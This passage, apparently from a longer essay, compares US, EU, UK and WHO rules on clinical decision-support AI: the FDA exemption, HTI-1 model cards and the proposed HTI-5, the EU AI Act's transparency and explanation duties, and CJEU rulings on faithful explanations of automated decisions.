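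The other change concerns urgent decisions and mostly affects where the rule appears. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the limit on time-critical use moved from the third criterion to the fourth. Such software was already a device and still is, but the move makes the FDA's reasoning clearer. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so no explanation can make the software exempt. In support, the agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to be worse when time is short.

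Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", though its examples give a rough idea. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. A program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt, while one that searches the record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. Alerts like Sepsis Watch and TREWS fall into the same category as the sepsis alarm, and the AI Clinician's hourly doses for patients in septic shock almost certainly do too.

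### One exempt program and one device

Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on disclosure. Both programs give a doctor a list of options for non-urgent use, and both identify their purpose, users and patients. The second analyses a radiologist's written report rather than an image.

| | Treatment for kidney failure: exempt | Follow-up after a mammogram: device |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Applies clinical guidelines to the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics | Uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites |
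| Inputs | Identified, with data quality requirements | Not adequately disclosed |
| Evidence | Names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them | Summarises performance, but not whether the validation data were independent or how cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity |
| This patient | Shows how the patient's facts match the guideline and whether any are missing | Does not show which key variables influenced the options |

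A doctor using the kidney program can open the guideline and the laboratory result and repeat the matching by hand. The program's explanation is almost automatically faithful, because the program does little besides apply written rules. The program resembles the short rule lists that Rudin recommends.

The developer of the mammogram program could not offer that. It could disclose the program's inputs and data and list the key variables for each patient. But if the algorithm is a black box, that list would have to come from a post hoc method, which may be wrong. The FDA sets no standard for how closely such a list must match the model. The exemption therefore favours software that people can read directly, though other software may still qualify with a plausible explanation.

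A program must be explainable to qualify for the exemption. A developer that does not want to meet this condition can instead accept that the program is a device and sell it with whatever authorisation it needs.

### Devices that read images

A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers image-reading software that detects lesions suspicious for cancer and helps doctors characterise them. The manufacturer has to describe the algorithm to the FDA, including its inputs, outputs and limitations. It also has to test the software alone and show that clinicians detect or diagnose better when they use it as intended. The labelling must summarise the tests, the data and the device's limitations.

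The regulation requires proof of performance and disclosure about the model, but not a reason for each marked spot. It leaves the diagnosis to a clinician. A heat map could be part of such a product, but its value would be in helping readers perform better.

Calling these devices "proven" needs some qualification, because manufacturers usually bring them to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Studies in which radiologists read stored images can also include a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening does, as Wolfe and colleagues' laptop experiment did. Such a study is good evidence that the software can help radiologists, but weaker evidence than the MASAI trial about what happens to patients.

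### Information about models in health records

A separate US rule applies to the software hospitals use to keep records. ONC, the federal office that certifies this software, issued the rule in January 2024 as part of a package called HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). Certified software supports care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

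Developers who supply a predictive tool as part of certified software must give users a set of "source attributes", including the tool's purpose, its training data and input features, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how it performed in testing. People often call this set a model card, and it closely resembles the Model Facts sheet that Duke wrote for Sepsis Watch. The rule applies whether or not the FDA counts the tool as a device.

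The rule requires only disclosure. It sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require reasons for individual predictions. For some attributes, including external validation, a developer may state that no information is available. Such a statement could still be useful. A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model, for example, would have learned that nobody outside the company had tested it. But Epic could also have met the requirement to disclose performance with a flattering figure calculated from complete hospital stays, which could have misled the hospital.

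The government now proposes to drop the requirement. ASTP/ONC, the same office under its new name, published the proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5) on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one revision would "fully remove" the model card. The office still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule in late August 2026. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, Drummond Group advises developers not to remove their existing disclosures in anticipation of the change.

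Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons for the proposal: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Clinical utility is a fair test of a disclosure rule, and it would also count against many explanations of individual answers. But model cards may help the people who buy a model more than the doctors who use it, and a study of bedside decisions would miss that benefit. If HTI-5 becomes final, developers who claim the FDA exemption will still have to make the basis of their recommendations reviewable. Hospitals would mainly lose information that they now receive in a standard form and can compare between products.

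### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

Most requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need this assessment are high-risk.

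Article 13 of the Act requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

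Suppose a sepsis program displays a risk of 60%. On a narrow reading, a hospital can interpret this figure if it knows how the developers tested the program and how many patients with that score turn out to have sepsis. On a broader reading, the hospital also needs to know why this patient scored 60%. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the words "where applicable" would make little sense if every system had to explain its answers.

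Article 13 may still bear on whether explanations are faithful. The instructions have to be "correct", so if a provider says that a panel shows the factors behind each score, an authority could test that claim and find it false. A provider that offers no explanation avoids this risk, so the rule may discourage false explanations more than it encourages true ones.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is the right target, since the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias. Most clinicians in the acute-care survey already saw overreliance as a risk to patients, but people who know about a bias may still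 fail to recognise a particular wrong recommendation.

Other rules cover proof of performance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and EU device law requires manufacturers to support their products with clinical evidence. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers by the EU's device experts, explains how the two laws apply together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it treats transparency as contributing to explainability. Such guidance helps with interpretation, but it cannot turn the words "where applicable" into a general duty to explain.

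### When the European rules start

None of these three articles binds the makers of AI medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the high-risk requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some decisions about access to public services.

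The Act will apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline could apply to decision support in public hospitals, depending on whether a hospital counts as a public authority.

The requirements may also narrow before they take effect. A new provision, Article 2(13), allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Device law has detailed rules on clinical evidence but much less on interpreting an algorithm's output, so Articles 13 and 14 look harder to replace than the duties on risk management. It is still unclear exactly which transparency duties will apply to a sepsis program in 2028.

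Lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the EU AI Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, but they did not do the same for medical devices. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the result as parallel requirements under the AI Act and medical device law. The Commission had separately proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main regime for medical AI, a plan that Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* discusses. If medical devices were moved as machinery was, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

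### A patient's right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act are for hospitals and their staff, but Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

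The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and being a medical device is not enough to qualify. The woman with pneumonia could not use it to ask why a program recommended 300 ml/h. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so the right applies to some rationing decisions, where the case for a faithful explanation is particularly strong.

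Deployers could find it difficult to explain the AI's role accurately. When a clinician makes the decision, the deployer has to know how much the AI's advice influenced them, and the clinician's own account may be wrong. For example, a triage nurse might sincerely report that the software only confirmed her view, even though it had changed her mind. A record of her assessment from before she saw the output would be better evidence.

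The start date of the Article 86 right is also unclear in practice. The Omnibus kept the planned date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the right depends on. Until December 2027, a hospital could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

### The procedure actually applied

EU data protection law contains an older right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the Court of Justice has interpreted strictly. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. In case C-203/22, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and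 how.

The word "actually" makes this the clearest demand for faithfulness in any of these rules. The company had given the customer a result that differed from the result of its real profiling. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, the court treated this discrepancy as part of what the company had to explain. A credible account of how credit scoring generally works would not have been enough.

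Disclosing the algorithm would not have been enough either, because few people could understand it. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as requiring a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

In a hypothetical case, software scores applicants for a weight-loss programme, and the health service automatically accepts everyone who scores at least 65. A man scores 60. The health service tells him that he would have scored 67 with one missed appointment last year instead of four. He now knows that missed appointments counted, and he can object that the hospital cancelled two of them. The figure of 67 is faithful only if it comes from rerunning the scoring software. A figure from a simpler model that approximates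 the software might be wrong, and would not obviously describe the procedure actually applied.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot automatically withhold it. The company has to give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets someone other than the developer compare the explanation with the system. The court that set this rule did not prescribe a technical test for the comparison, and a counterfactual for one applicant shows little about how the program treats everybody else.

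This right is strong but applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually does not cover decisions a doctor makes after considering a recommendation. However, human sign-off does not always put a decision outside the right. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a German agency whose credit scores strongly influenced lenders. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

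The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that nearly always follows a score when allocating places on a treatment programme. Even if the Nairobi clinics had been in Europe, it would be much harder to apply to their alerts, because clinicians there seldom followed them in full. So a legal right to a faithful explanation would depend partly on how much clinicians defer to the software, which hospitals seldom measure.

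### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates clinical AI mainly through general device law. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, but no specific rule requires software to explain each output. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for machine learning devices. The principles recommend clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic", which allows for devices whose logic is not available. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

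The UK kept its own version of EU data protection law after Brexit. Its courts may take account of the Austrian judgment but do not have to follow it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) issues recommendations that are not binding. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health includes transparency, explainability and intelligibility among six principles. In it, the WHO recommends that explanations suit the capacity of the people who receive them, and acknowledges a possible trade-off between explainability and accuracy. In its 2023 advice to regulators, the WHO put more weight on documentation, risk management and validation with independent data. The explainability principle does not settle whether an explanation must be faithful as well as intelligible.

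### Four demands compared

The table classifies the rules on software by what they require. It counts a duty to publish test results as disclosure unless the product must also pass the tests.

| Rule | Faithful explanation of a decision | Disclosure about the model | Human oversight | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Implied, but with no test | Yes | Clinician must not rely primarily on the software | No |
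| FDA rule on cancer-detection software | No | Yes | Clinician makes the diagnosis | Yes |
| HTI-1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (from August 2028 for devices) | No general duty, but instructions must be correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for automated decisions | Only as far as the person needs it | Right to human intervention | No |
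| UK device law | No | Yes | No specific duty | Yes |
| WHO guidance (not binding) | Not clearly | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The rule that comes closest to requiring faithful explanations covers very few treatment decisions, because doctors make most of them. The rules that apply to more clinical software mainly require disclosure or evidence of performance. Doctors' own duties are similar, and discrimination law is the main area where a court checks whether the stated reason was the real one. A patient who suspects that a sepsis program gave her less fluid because of her sex might therefore do better to bring a discrimination claim than to ask for an explanation under the AI Act, though she would still need somebody to rerun the program with only her sex changed.
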